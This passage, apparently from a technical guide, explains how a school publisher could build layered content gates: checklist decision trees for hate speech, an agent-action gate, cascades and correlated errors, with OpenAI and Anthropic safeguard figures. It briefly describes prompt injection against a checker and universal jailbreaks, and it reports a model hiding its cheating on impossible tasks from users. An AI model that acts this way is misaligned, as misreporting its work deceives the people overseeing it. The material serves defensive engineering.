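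The ten answers can combine in 1,024 ways. A standard algorithm builds a small decision tree from the answers by choosing the question that best separates hateful posts from others, then repeating this within each resulting group. Girón and colleagues used the algorithm's default settings, except that they required every exit to cover at least 1% of the training data.

Girón and colleagues describe a protected target as necessary for hate speech, but they chose not to make the target question a compulsory first step. Each dataset has its own, often unstated, definition of hate speech, which depends on its guidelines, culture and annotators, and a fixed rule would impose one definition that might not match the labels. In the learned trees, the target question had little influence. Dehumanization mattered most, followed by threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. They suggest that dehumanizing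 content already implies a target, so asking about it separately adds little.

This is sensible for predicting how a particular group of annotators would label a post. The publisher instead wants to impose its own definition, which is its written rule. It could still train a tree on its reviewers' past decisions and compare that tree with the rule. If the learned tree hardly used the purpose question, for example, the reviewers may have been ignoring the exception for teaching.

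### How well the learned tree worked

Girón and colleagues tested eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading models, on five datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain, Stormfront (posts from a white supremacist forum), ETHOS and HateCheck. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

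The checklist beat asking the model directly in 37 of 40 comparisons. The three losses, all with Llama models, ranged from .011 to .018. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 27B on HateXplain, from .605 to .802. Splitting the question up may explain only part of the gains, because the checklist also had examples in every prompt and a tree trained on labelled posts from other datasets, while the direct prompt had no examples.

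Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on labelled posts, was a stronger baseline. The table gives AUC for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model. "Home" means unseen posts from the dataset used for training, and "elsewhere" is the average over the other four datasets. The last column covers all eight models.

| Training dataset | Checklist, home | Fine-tuned, home | Checklist, elsewhere | Fine-tuned, elsewhere | Models for which the checklist won elsewhere |
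|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | .846 | .913 | .870 | .889 | 0 of 8 |
| HateXplain | .837 | .915 | .883 | .864 | 5 of 8 |
| Stormfront | .900 | .950 | .846 | .862 | 3 of 8 |

Fine-tuning beat the checklist in 23 of 24 comparisons on the dataset used for training and tied in the other. On other datasets it won 16 of 24, including all eight in which the training data came from Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied dataset. The checklist did give some protection against bad failures. Mistral 24B fine-tuned on HateXplain averaged only .658 on other datasets, compared with .901 for the checklist.

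Girón and colleagues' claim that the checklist is consistently more robust across datasets depends heavily on a ratio, which divides a method's score on other datasets by its score on the dataset it was trained on. A low score on the original dataset raises this ratio. With Llama 3 1B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist's ratio is 108% and fine-tuning's is 99%, yet the checklist's AUC on other datasets is .684, far below fine-tuning's .851. A publisher with plenty of varied labelled data would probably get better accuracy from fine-tuning. The checklist is more attractive if the data are narrow or the definition changes often, because retraining the small tree takes almost no computation once the model has answered the questions.

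### A policy compiled into questions, a rule and code

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which turns a written policy into a gate without training a tree. It checks the actions of AI agents, such as cancelling a customer's flight, rather than prose. Before deployment, a language model reads the company's policy and produces, for each type of action, a list of yes-or-no questions, a Boolean rule that combines the answers, and a short program that checks facts in the company's records.

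The rule for cancelling a reservation joins eight conditions with AND. For example, the customer must have requested and confirmed the cancellation, and no part of the trip may have been flown. Another condition is met if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason for cancelling. The program handles dates and sums, which the question-answering model does badly. If any condition fails, JevAct flags the action. Woike and colleagues call a tree with all its early exits on one side a "rake". The order of its questions never affects the verdict.

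A decision model called Kev answers the questions with probabilities rather than text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. Everything else counts as "yes", so the gate is lenient and passes an action when Kev's answer is uncertain. On 260 labelled airline actions, Kev's answers at this threshold caught 32 of the 101 wrong actions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones.

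Before deployment, the system also drops any question that produces a confident verdict of violation on more than 10% of the logged actions it applies to. The reasoning is that real violations are rare, so if a question does this, Kev probably can't answer it from the conversation or the policy doesn't require it. This filter removed 17 of 86 questions for the airline and 5 of 75 for a telecom company. It doesn't use information about which actions were wrong, so it could also remove a good question about a rule that agents often break.

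When JevAct flags an action, the agent receives feedback and can revise its proposal, at most twice. After that, the next proposal goes ahead without a check. This limit keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also means JevAct can't permanently block anything. A school publisher couldn't use it in this form, because a hateful joke would get through on the third attempt.

The tests used simulated customers. On the telecom tasks, all eight agents improved with JevAct, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%. On the airline tasks, four of six agents improved on this measure and two got slightly worse. The telecom version had an extra check for untried troubleshooting steps when an agent was about to give up. Giving up too early was the main failure there, so the largest gains may have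 come from making agents persist rather than from stopping forbidden actions. The telecom improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer.

These comparisons test the whole harness, including the feedback and the extra attempts, and not the gate alone. A smaller airline trial with GPT-4.1 as the agent tested some of the parts separately:

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No JevAct | 50.0% |
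| Every action flagged once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Program checks only | 68.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |

This was a single run of 50 tasks, so small differences mean little, but it does suggest that most of the benefit came from the program checks. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, flagging actions at random helped as much as the full gate, so the benefit may have come entirely from the chance to try again. The publisher may not see similar gains, because its rule has few dates or sums for a program to check. The questions also could not catch 42 of the 101 wrong airline actions, because the questions covered the company's policy but not what the customer had asked for.

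### Is a readable path an explanation?

Suppose the gate stops a teacher's worksheet and the publisher shows her the path: target yes, attack yes, quotation no. Girón and colleagues would call this decision logic fully transparent. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* makes a similar case for simple trees in medical diagnosis, arguing that they can be understandable without giving up accuracy. The path is more useful to the teacher than a classifier's score of 0.83 because she can see which answer mattered and dispute it, perhaps by pointing out that the offensive sentence is in quotation marks.

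A doctor who uses the chest-pain tree can look at the electrocardiogram, but in xList-Hate the answers come from a language model, and a readable path can make a doubtful answer look solid. One of the paper's examples is an angry post about the police, Muslims and a pride parade. The path records that the post contains a slur, endorses the message and dehumanizes people, but the model's justification shows that it counted the word "lunatics" as the slur.

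A path also can't show factors that the tree's questions leave out. Another example contains a racial slur, but its annotators labelled it as not hateful, which Girón and colleagues consider a clear mistake. The annotators may instead have thought that the writer was using the word about his own group. None of the ten questions is about who is speaking, so the path can't show whether this was their reason.

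Even the people who built the system can misread a path. Girón and colleagues say the checklist rejected a violent insult against one person partly because the insult didn't target a group, but the path for that post doesn't include the target question. The target came up only in the model's justification for its answer about dehumanization. The decision was also very close, with a score of .52, and the other four examples scored between .51 and .60. The path doesn't show how close a decision was, because it lists the answers in the same form whatever the score.

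The justifications help a reviewer find errors, and one exposed the mistake about "lunatics". It is less clear whether they explain the answers, because Girón and colleagues didn't test whether changing a justification would change the answer that follows it. The model might have answered "yes" for some other reason and written a plausible justification. Kev gives no justifications.

JevAct provides some evidence of how much the verdict can depend on the model that answers the questions. *Think Before You Act* reports a test in which three sizes of Kev judged the same 609 telecom cases, using the same questions and thresholds. In each case, an agent was about to give up. The smallest model reached the same decision as the largest in 90.6% of cases. In the other 9.4%, the verdict depended on which model gave the answers, and nothing in the written policy could explain the difference. The program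 checks don't have this problem. If a program calculates that a customer booked 312 hours ago, past the 24-hour limit, anyone with the record can repeat the calculation.

The path therefore fully explains how the answers produced the verdict, but it does not explain the answers themselves. This matters more for some questions than for others. The teacher can check within seconds whether a sentence is a quotation. But if she disputes the answer that her worksheet demeans people, the path gives her nothing to check that answer against, so she needs someone at the publisher who can read the worksheet and overrule the model.

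## Layering checks before, during and after generation

The publisher can't have a person read every worksheet, and even its four-question tree may need several calls to a language model for one item. Most requests from pupils and teachers have nothing to do with race, religion or origin, so it makes sense to run quick checks on everything and keep the more demanding ones for the few items that look suspicious. How well this works depends on the evidence available to each check and on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

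### What evidence each position provides

A pre-generation check can use the request, any attached files and perhaps the earlier conversation. Blocking a request at this stage ensures that no pupil sees the content, but the decision relies on a prediction of what the model would produce, which can easily be wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company wrote prompts to elicit violating images, but only 685 of the 3,112 resulting images (22%) broke its policies. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and can use tools before it draws, the share was 6.7%, because OpenAI trained that mode to turn bad requests into harmless pictures. A check that blocked all of these prompts would have judged their intent correctly, but most of its blocks would have prevented a harmless image. The opposite error, allowing a request that leads to harmful content,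 is more worrying for a school. A pupil may ask for a funny story about the new family in the street, and the model may fill it with stereotypes that the pupil didn't ask for.

An output check can lack context, so the publisher should send the request along with the content. The check also has to examine the content in the form that does the harm. When OpenAI added animated GIFs to its image generator in version 2.6, it explained that the motion or order of the frames can create a violation even if every frame is acceptable, according to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). Some of its limits on GIFs are stricter than those on still images, and it acknowledged that violations in motion remain hard to detect. For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI ran video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions through its safety models,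 though a transcript would presumably miss a mocking accent.

A check during generation has only part of the content, but it may also have access to the model's internal state. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then resumes or blocks the answer. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A publisher that rents a model over the internet usually can't access its activations, so it would have to rely on the provider for this kind of check.

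A check on a single exchange can also miss a pattern spread across many conversations, as when a pupil could ask for a racist song one harmless-looking line at a time. OpenAI runs separate automated systems that look for such patterns, and it may send an account that reaches a risk threshold to a deeper automated review or to a human reviewer.

### From exact rules to a person

A typical system runs the fastest check first. The publisher might start with exact rules, such as a list of slurs and the titles of known hate songs. These take almost no time and always return the same result for the same text. But a quoted slur also matches the list, so a match should usually only send the content on for closer checking.

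The decision tree comes next, and it mostly determines which check is used for each question. A small, fast model can probably handle the target question, because it only has to recognize whether a text refers to people by race, religion or origin. Most texts leave the stack at this point, which makes it practical to run the later checks on the rest.

A learned classifier can then score the content on the attack question. The publisher might pass everything that scores below 0.2, as the Diwali worksheet probably would, and send the rest to a policy-reading model. That model receives the publisher's full rule, the request and the content, and answers the questions about quotation and purpose, which depend most on the surrounding text.

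Items that the checks can't settle go to a human reviewer. If the publisher's reviewer can read 100 items a day and the checks send 300, the other 200 have to wait or receive a default verdict. The publisher should choose that default in advance, because a teacher preparing tomorrow's lesson can't wait three days.

### What a gate can do besides block

| Action | Example for the publisher | Main risk |
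|---|---|---|
| Pass | Release the worksheet about fractions | A missed violation reaches the class |
| Block | Refuse the joke about immigrants | An acceptable request fails |
| Ask | Request the lesson plan for the speech | The user gives a false answer |
| Rewrite | Add the speaker, date and an explanation to a bare quotation | The new version distorts the source or still breaks the rule |
| Send to another model | Have a more cautious model write the answer | The answer is less useful |
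| Escalate | Give the speech to a reviewer | The user has to wait |

Asking the user for more information works best if the answer includes evidence the gate can check. If the only question is whether the speech is for a lesson, pupils will soon learn to say yes, whereas a lesson plan takes some effort to fake. A rewrite is new content, so it needs another output check. The publisher also has to limit the number of rewrites and block the content if the last one fails the check.

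OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model if the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, block it. These safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI accepts that they also hinder legitimate users. The fallback makes sense for hacking, where a weaker model can do less damage, but it wouldn't help much with the publisher's rule, because a weaker model can still write a racist joke.

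### When a hard rule should override a model

A hard rule is an exact check whose result applies regardless of the model's conclusion. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers, has a language model label each post "safe", "review" or "block". A program then searches the post for contact details and banned words, and changes the label to "block" if it finds any. In one example, a post praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal. The model labels it "safe" because it is promotional but doesn't seem harmful, and the program then changes the label to "block" because of the address. The log records the model's label and reasoning beside the override, so a reviewer can see that they disagreed.

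Temporal recommends this design because language models can invent things and can follow instructions hidden in the text they are judging. For example, a pupil might add a line telling the checker to answer "safe", but that line would have no effect on a program that searches for email addresses.

However, a hard rule's verdict should be final only if every match justifies it. For the publisher, a link to a known extremist site might qualify. A slur doesn't, because a news report may quote it. Even the email rule would block a worksheet on formal letters that uses an invented address. Temporal's rules can only make a verdict stricter. This matters because a rule that forced a pass, for example for any request containing the word "lesson", would let any pupil bypass the gate.

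### How the errors of several checks combine

Suppose three checks each catch 80% of violations and wrongly stop 1% of acceptable content. Suppose they are also independent, meaning that one check's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance that another check gets it wrong. If any one check can block an item, a violation gets through only when all three miss it, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of violations. The publisher could instead require all three to agree before blocking, or block by majority vote.

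| Who can block | Violations caught | Acceptable content stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% | 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% |
| At least two of three | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% | 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.03% |
| All three together | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 0.01³ = 0.0001% |

Out of 100,000 acceptable worksheets, the gate would wrongly stop 2,970 if any single check could block a worksheet, about 30 with a majority vote, and most likely none if all three checks had to agree. The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single check, but the publisher has to run at least two checks on every item.

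A cascade avoids most of that overhead. *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) introduced the design to find faces in pictures. Most regions of a picture contain no face, so the detector discarded unpromising regions early and used more computation on the promising ones. This made it fast enough to process 15 frames per second. A content gate can use the same approach because most traffic is harmless.

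Suppose the first stage flags 99% of violations and 5% of harmless traffic. The second stage examines only flagged items, and confirms 95% of the violations and 1% of the harmless items among them:

caught = 0.99 × 0.95 = 94%

wrongly stopped = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

If violations are rare, the second stage handles only about 5% of the traffic. If the first stage uses one unit of compute per item and the second uses 100, the cascade averages about 6 units per item, compared with 100 for running the second stage on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, applies this idea at a large scale and reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with an earlier classifier, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

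A cascade can't recover violations that its first stage passes. In this example, it can catch at most 99% of violations, however good the second stage is. The losses add up with more stages. If ten stages each catch 99% of the violations that reach them, the cascade catches only 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging content, even if this causes many false alarms.

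The figure of 0.05% also assumes that the second stage wrongly confirms only 1% of the harmless items that reach it. That is doubtful, because these items aren't typical: the first stage has already mistaken them for violations. Many might be history lessons that quote racists, which are difficult for any check. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 20% of these harmless items, the cascade would stop 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of harmless traffic, 20 times as much.

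### Shared blind spots

Checks often miss the same things. Suppose some violations use a new coded insult that none of the three checks can recognize. Each check still catches 80% of all violations, and the checks are independent on everything except the coded insults. If the coded insults make up a share b of violations, each check must catch 0.8 / (1 − b) of the rest. If any check may block, the three together catch:

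caught = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − 0.8 / (1 − b))³]

| Violations that no check can recognize | Caught if any check may block | Caught if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 63.2% |
| 15% | 85.0% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If the three checks share a blind spot covering 10% of violations, the gate misses more than twelve times as many violations as it would if the checks failed independently. If the blind spot covers 20%, all three checks miss exactly the same violations, so the publisher catches no more with three checks than with one.

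False alarms can overlap too. Suppose half of each check's false alarms fall on the same history lessons, so that all three checks wrongly flag the same 0.5% of acceptable content. A gate that blocks content only when all three agree would then stop at least 0.5% of acceptable content, which is 5,000 times the 0.0001% it would stop if the false alarms were independent. The average rate also doesn't show that the gate would block history teachers far more often than maths teachers.

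The publisher can reduce the overlap in mistakes by using checks that differ in their evidence, training examples and underlying model. To "decorrelate" its safeguards, OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6's training to respond safely to dangerous biology requests separate from its classifiers. Three slightly reworded prompts to the same language model would probably share most of their mistakes. Deliberate attacks make the problem worse, because an attacker can try hundreds of wordings to find one that gets past every check.

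### OpenAI's image generator

OpenAI has published figures for the separate layers of checks in its image generator, which can be used to test how independent the layers are. In version 2.5, a model trained to reason about policies and intent checks all the text and images that go into the generator, after the check on the request and before the one on the finished image. OpenAI also analyzes the prompt and any uploaded picture together to find malicious edits, because an ordinary photograph of a classmate and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine into something abusive. The same reasoning model judges the finished image. If any one of these checks blocks, no image appears. OpenAI also monitors use afterwards, and in some cases suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

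The Images 2.0 card gives the catch rate for each layer. OpenAI had a model judge each generated image ten times, used the consensus to identify violating images, and then checked whether the prompt layer or the image layer would have caught them. The last row of the table is calculated from the two separate rates.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
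| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected if the layers were independent | 97.1% | 88.0% |

The two layers miss images almost independently. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 violating images. The prompt layer caught 60 of these, or 69%, somewhat below its overall rate of 77.2%. Both layers missed the other 27, whereas about 20 would be expected if their misses were independent. A likely reason for the small overlap is that one layer judges the prompt's text and the other judges the image.

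Thinking mode produces far fewer violating images but has lower catch rates, perhaps because the remaining violations come from requests that sound more innocent. In both modes, fewer than 1% of attempts produced a violating image that neither layer would catch. A catch rate is therefore a poor measure of a product's safety without the number of violations that reach the gate. The figures also depend on a model's judgement of what counts as a violation, and if that model misses some of the same violations as the gate, the real catch rates are lower.

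For version 2.5, OpenAI reported results by topic instead of by layer. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the stack blocked 21.9% of the test prompts, and another 1.09% produced a violating image that it would have shown. Dividing the first figure by the sum of both gives a catch rate of about 95%. The rate calculated this way is over 99% for sexual content but only 78% for help with wrongdoing. These rates are probably too high, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless images. OpenAI tested version 2.6 on 3,077 difficult prompts. Arab48 reports that 1.72% produced an unblocked violating image with Sunburst and 2.14% with the faster Flare model. OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference from version 2.5.

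Like the card for version 2.5, the one for version 2.0 gives no over-blocking rate, but OpenAI did publish one for an older generator, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test:

| Setup | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
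| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

Letting the chat model refuse as well cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. This is expected when any layer can block, because each new layer adds its own false alarms. The test used unusually difficult conversations, so ordinary users presumably encountered fewer refusals. In a school with a similar gate, an added layer could still block many legitimate history lessons while catching only a few more violations.

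### A topic filter and a reasoning model

OpenAI checks text about biological and chemical weapons and about hacking in two stages. In GPT-5.6, fast classifiers first determine only whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, the message goes to a safety reasoner, a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner compares the message with a written taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks responses that fall into the high-risk categories. The classifiers can flag messages broadly because a flag alone doesn't block anything, so a student's question about how vaccines work may reach the reasoner and still be answered. The publisher's target question similarly selects content for closer review.

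OpenAI tested the full cascade on deliberately difficult examples from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic data:

| Subject | Prompts caught | Generated responses caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the prompt and response checks were independent and either could block, they would together catch 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the overall figure is less than one point above the figure for responses alone, which suggests that both checks miss many of the same examples. The comparison is tentative, because OpenAI doesn't state that the three figures cover the same examples. But overlap would make sense, since the same kind of classifier and the same reasoner judge both the prompt and the response. The image stack, by contrast, can compare words with a picture.

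OpenAI can accept some misses because it expects severe harm to take many steps. An attacker may need dozens or hundreds of successful exchanges to build a cyberweapon, and a block at any of them causes delay. If each exchange had an independent 20% chance of getting through, ten in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts. That estimate doesn't hold for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests without a redesign, because the exchanges are then no longer independent. The UK's AI Security Institute found such jailbreaks in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours, although it could see the policy wording and the reasoner's thinking, which an ordinary attacker couldn't. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones. The publisher can't rely on harm taking many steps, because a single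 hateful joke on a pupil's screen is already the harm it wants to prevent.

### Asking the model to check itself

Instead of building an outside gate, the publisher could put its four questions in the assistant's standing instructions and tell it to answer them before sending anything. This needs no second model, and the assistant already has the whole conversation and can revise a draft before anyone receives it. But the same model then writes the content and checks it. If a pupil persuades it that a demeaning joke is harmless satire, it may well repeat that judgment when it answers the four questions. The publisher also can't replace the checker without replacing the assistant.

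Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested how closely models' behaviour matches the rules they state. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, Mittal asked a model what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether a fictional or professional setting changes its answer, and how it would put the rule in one sentence. Another step classified the stated rule as an absolute refusal, a refusal with exceptions, a rule that also depends on framing, or too vague to test. The models then received test requests in fresh conversations, with no reminder of their earlier answers. The score is the share of testable responses that matched the stated rule.

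The reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.80, GPT-4.1 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.25. In most mismatches, the model's stated rule was to always refuse, but it complied. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stated an absolute rule against religious proselytizing but never followed it in the test. The score for o4-mini, however, excludes 13 of the 45 categories (29%) because the model gave no testable rule for them. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories, so a publisher that switched models could get a noticeably different policy without changing its instructions.

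The low scores may partly reflect the way Mittal measured compliance. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful requests in their original form but only 23% of the altered versions, which include translations and ciphers. A program counted a substantial answer as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases, so it could have miscounted a refusal in another language or a confused reply to a cipher. DeepSeek-V3.1 also judged unclear cases, even though it was one of the models under test.

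Mittal's test also differs from a checklist in use, where the model would see the publisher's questions each time. Newer models may follow such instructions much better. But a model's account of its own behaviour can still be misleading. OpenAI reports that when the AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, the model often played down or left out its cheating in messages to the user, while describing it as cheating in its reasoning. A completed checklist is also a model's report on its own work, so it doesn't prove that the content passed.

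The publisher could still use a self-applied checklist as an extra layer. The assistant would return its four answers in a fixed format with each worksheet, and the outside gate would answer the same questions without access to them. If the assistant reports a quotation and the outside gate finds none, the worksheet is a good candidate for review, given the reviewer's limited time. Agreement between the two checks is weaker evidence, especially if both run on the same underlying model.

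## Hand-written rules compared with learned classifiers

The publisher needs a way to answer each question in its tree, such as a word list, a formula or a model. The choice affects accuracy, speed and cost. It also determines where the value judgement is stored, and so what the publisher must change if it decides, for example, that mocking a regional accent counts as an attack.

### Where the value judgement is stored

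| Kind of check | How it works | Where the value judgement is stored | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Flags text that contains a listed term | In text: the choice of terms | Edit the list |
| Boolean rule | Combines yes-or-no facts in a formula | In text: the formula | Edit the formula |
| Policy-reading model | Compares content with a written policy | In the policy text, and partly in the model's weights | Edit the policy and test whether the verdicts follow |
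| Decision model | Gives a probability for each permitted answer to a question | In the wording of the question and its answers, and partly in the weights | Edit the question and test it |
| Trained classifier | Scores content using patterns from labelled examples | In the labels, and after training in the weights | Relabel examples and retrain |

A Boolean rule still needs a person or a model to supply the facts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) separates recording the facts from applying the rule for images. Annotators first record what a picture shows, such as hard drugs or a licence plate. Each policy is a short program that uses those recorded facts, so the same picture can pass under one policy and fail under another without anyone looking at it again. The separation isn't perfect, because one of the recorded facts, whether a picture contains scam text, is already a judgement.

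In policy-reading models and decision models, the value comes from both the publisher's text and the model's earlier training. That training has given the model its own tendencies about what counts as harmful, which may not match the text. xList-Hate also combines hand-written and learned parts, since people wrote its questions but an algorithm learned from labels how to combine the answers.

### Word lists and the 2002 filter test

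A word list is the easiest check to inspect, but it can't distinguish a page about breast cancer from pornography if both contain the same word. An early measurement of this problem came from web filters in American schools and libraries. In 2000, the US Congress made pornography-blocking software a condition of some federal funding. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization, published a test of such software in *See No Evil* (2002).

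Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published the full results in a medical journal as *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They imitated teenagers' searches on 24 health topics and ran six searches for pornography. They sorted the sites they found by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and others, then tested seven filters at two or three levels of strictness.

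| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Moving from the least to the most restrictive setting blocked about 20 more of the pornographic sites in the sample and about 560 more of the health sites. The setting mattered more than the brand, since at the least restrictive level every product blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites overall. Even at that level, though, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites returned by some searches related to sexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay".

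The study measured what the filters blocked rather than how they worked, so it isn't a pure test of word lists. According to *Study*, an InternetNews report from the time, several of the programs often blocked any word associated with sex, which would explain why sexual health pages were affected most. The school publisher could expect a similar pattern from a strict list of slurs, with history and religious education teachers getting most of the false alarms.

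### What HateCheck found in early classifiers

A classifier trained on labelled examples should be able to learn from context that a word is sometimes harmless. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers had learned this. They wrote 3,728 short cases for 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful content, and the other eleven contain acceptable sentences that look similar, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five annotators judged every case, and the team dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with its label.

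To choose the tests, the team interviewed 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate. One complained that when people quote an abuser to call that person out, moderation systems flag the quotation. The publisher has the same problem with its news summary.

The team tested two BERT-based classifiers and two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each classified correctly.

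| Test | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | 89–91% | 99% | 8% |
| Hatred with digits in place of letters | 44–48% | 68% | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12–13% | 4% | 96% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 27–33% | 16% | 80% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 33–40% | 28% | 19% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 21–59% | 84% | 100% |

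Perspective caught nearly all explicit hatred but also flagged 96% of the sentences that reject it. SiftNinja did well on most of the acceptable cases because it flagged very little. One BERT model flagged almost four in five neutral sentences such as "I live with two [group]", so the name of a group was often enough to trigger it. These classifiers behaved rather like word lists, but the lists were learned rather than written by hand, and nobody could edit them.

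Language models have since reduced some of these errors. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3, given a written definition of hate speech, misjudged only 6% of hateful cases that replaced letters with digits and 8% of neutral mentions, but 37% of cases of negated hate. Cases that quoted hate to condemn it remained a serious problem. Llama-3 misjudged 94% of them, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

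Those models are now old, but newer ones can still raise many false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku labelled 1.25 million replies and comments from news sites as toxic or not. It flagged 65% of the comments that human raters had marked as toxic, and 19% of the other comments they rated. A publisher should therefore test any new model on quoted and negated hate before relying on it, even if its overall accuracy is high.

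### How much labelled data matters

The publisher could train its own classifier or write questions for a ready-made model. Rafe and Das provide the broadest comparison of these options. They tested eight decision models, four generative language models and several conventional classifiers on the same items. The tasks included making 2,000 decisions about invoices, customer service, security incidents and the records of AI agents, and sorting users' requests into 150 categories, called intents. Four more tasks, such as judging how polite a request is, came from social science.

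None of the tasks is a value gate. The closest is predicting whether a discussion between Wikipedia editors will turn into a personal attack. The table gives accuracy for selected models. Jev is a commercial decision model hosted by its vendor, and Gemma-4-31B is a general language model. DeBERTa is a small encoder, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The first row shows DeBERTa fine-tuned on each task's labels, and the last row shows it with no training on the task.

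| Model | Workflow decisions | Intents | Politeness | Emotion | Future attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, with task labels | .793 | .953 | .729 | .938 | .592 |
| Jev | .732 | .913 | .657 | .504 | .558 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .741 | .942 | .661 | .474 | .588 |
| DeBERTa, without task labels | .411 | .507 | .400 | .651 | .514 |

With task labels, the encoder had the highest accuracy on every task in the main comparison except one about who holds power in a conversation. It has under half a billion parameters and answers in about 58 milliseconds. Without task labels, Jev was far more accurate than the encoder on workflows and intents. Gemma matched Jev on workflows and beat it on intents, so a decision model's advantage is more in its price and usable probabilities than in its accuracy. On workflows, Jev cost $0.0079 per thousand decisions and Gemma cost $0.0623.

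A classifier can also learn patterns in how its examples were labelled instead of the concept the labels are meant to capture. The emotion labels came from hashtags on social media posts. The small decision model decider-2b, whose training data included posts from the same collection, scored .803 on this task against Jev's .504. On a second set of posts, labelled by human raters, the two scored about the same, at .618 and .604. If the publisher trained a classifier on its reviewers' past decisions, it would also learn any habits they had, such as stopping every worksheet that mentions Islam.

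Labels also help little when the text doesn't contain the answer. On the task about future attacks, where guessing gives 50%, no model exceeded 59.2%.

### Four results for tree builders

Rafe and Das also varied how they asked the questions. When Jev chose directly among 150 intents, its accuracy was .913. When it first chose one of ten broad domains and then an intent within that domain, accuracy fell to .673. Most of the errors came from the first step, where Jev chose the right domain only 70.3% of the time, and a wrong domain left no correct intent to choose from. When the domain was right, Jev chose the right intent in 96% of cases (.673 / .703).

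Splitting a question helped in CLUE, where the parts asked about things visible in a picture, but the domain question was more abstract than the one it replaced. The publisher's tree starts with a fairly concrete question about who the text refers to, which is less risky than starting by asking whether a worksheet is "education, entertainment or news" would be.

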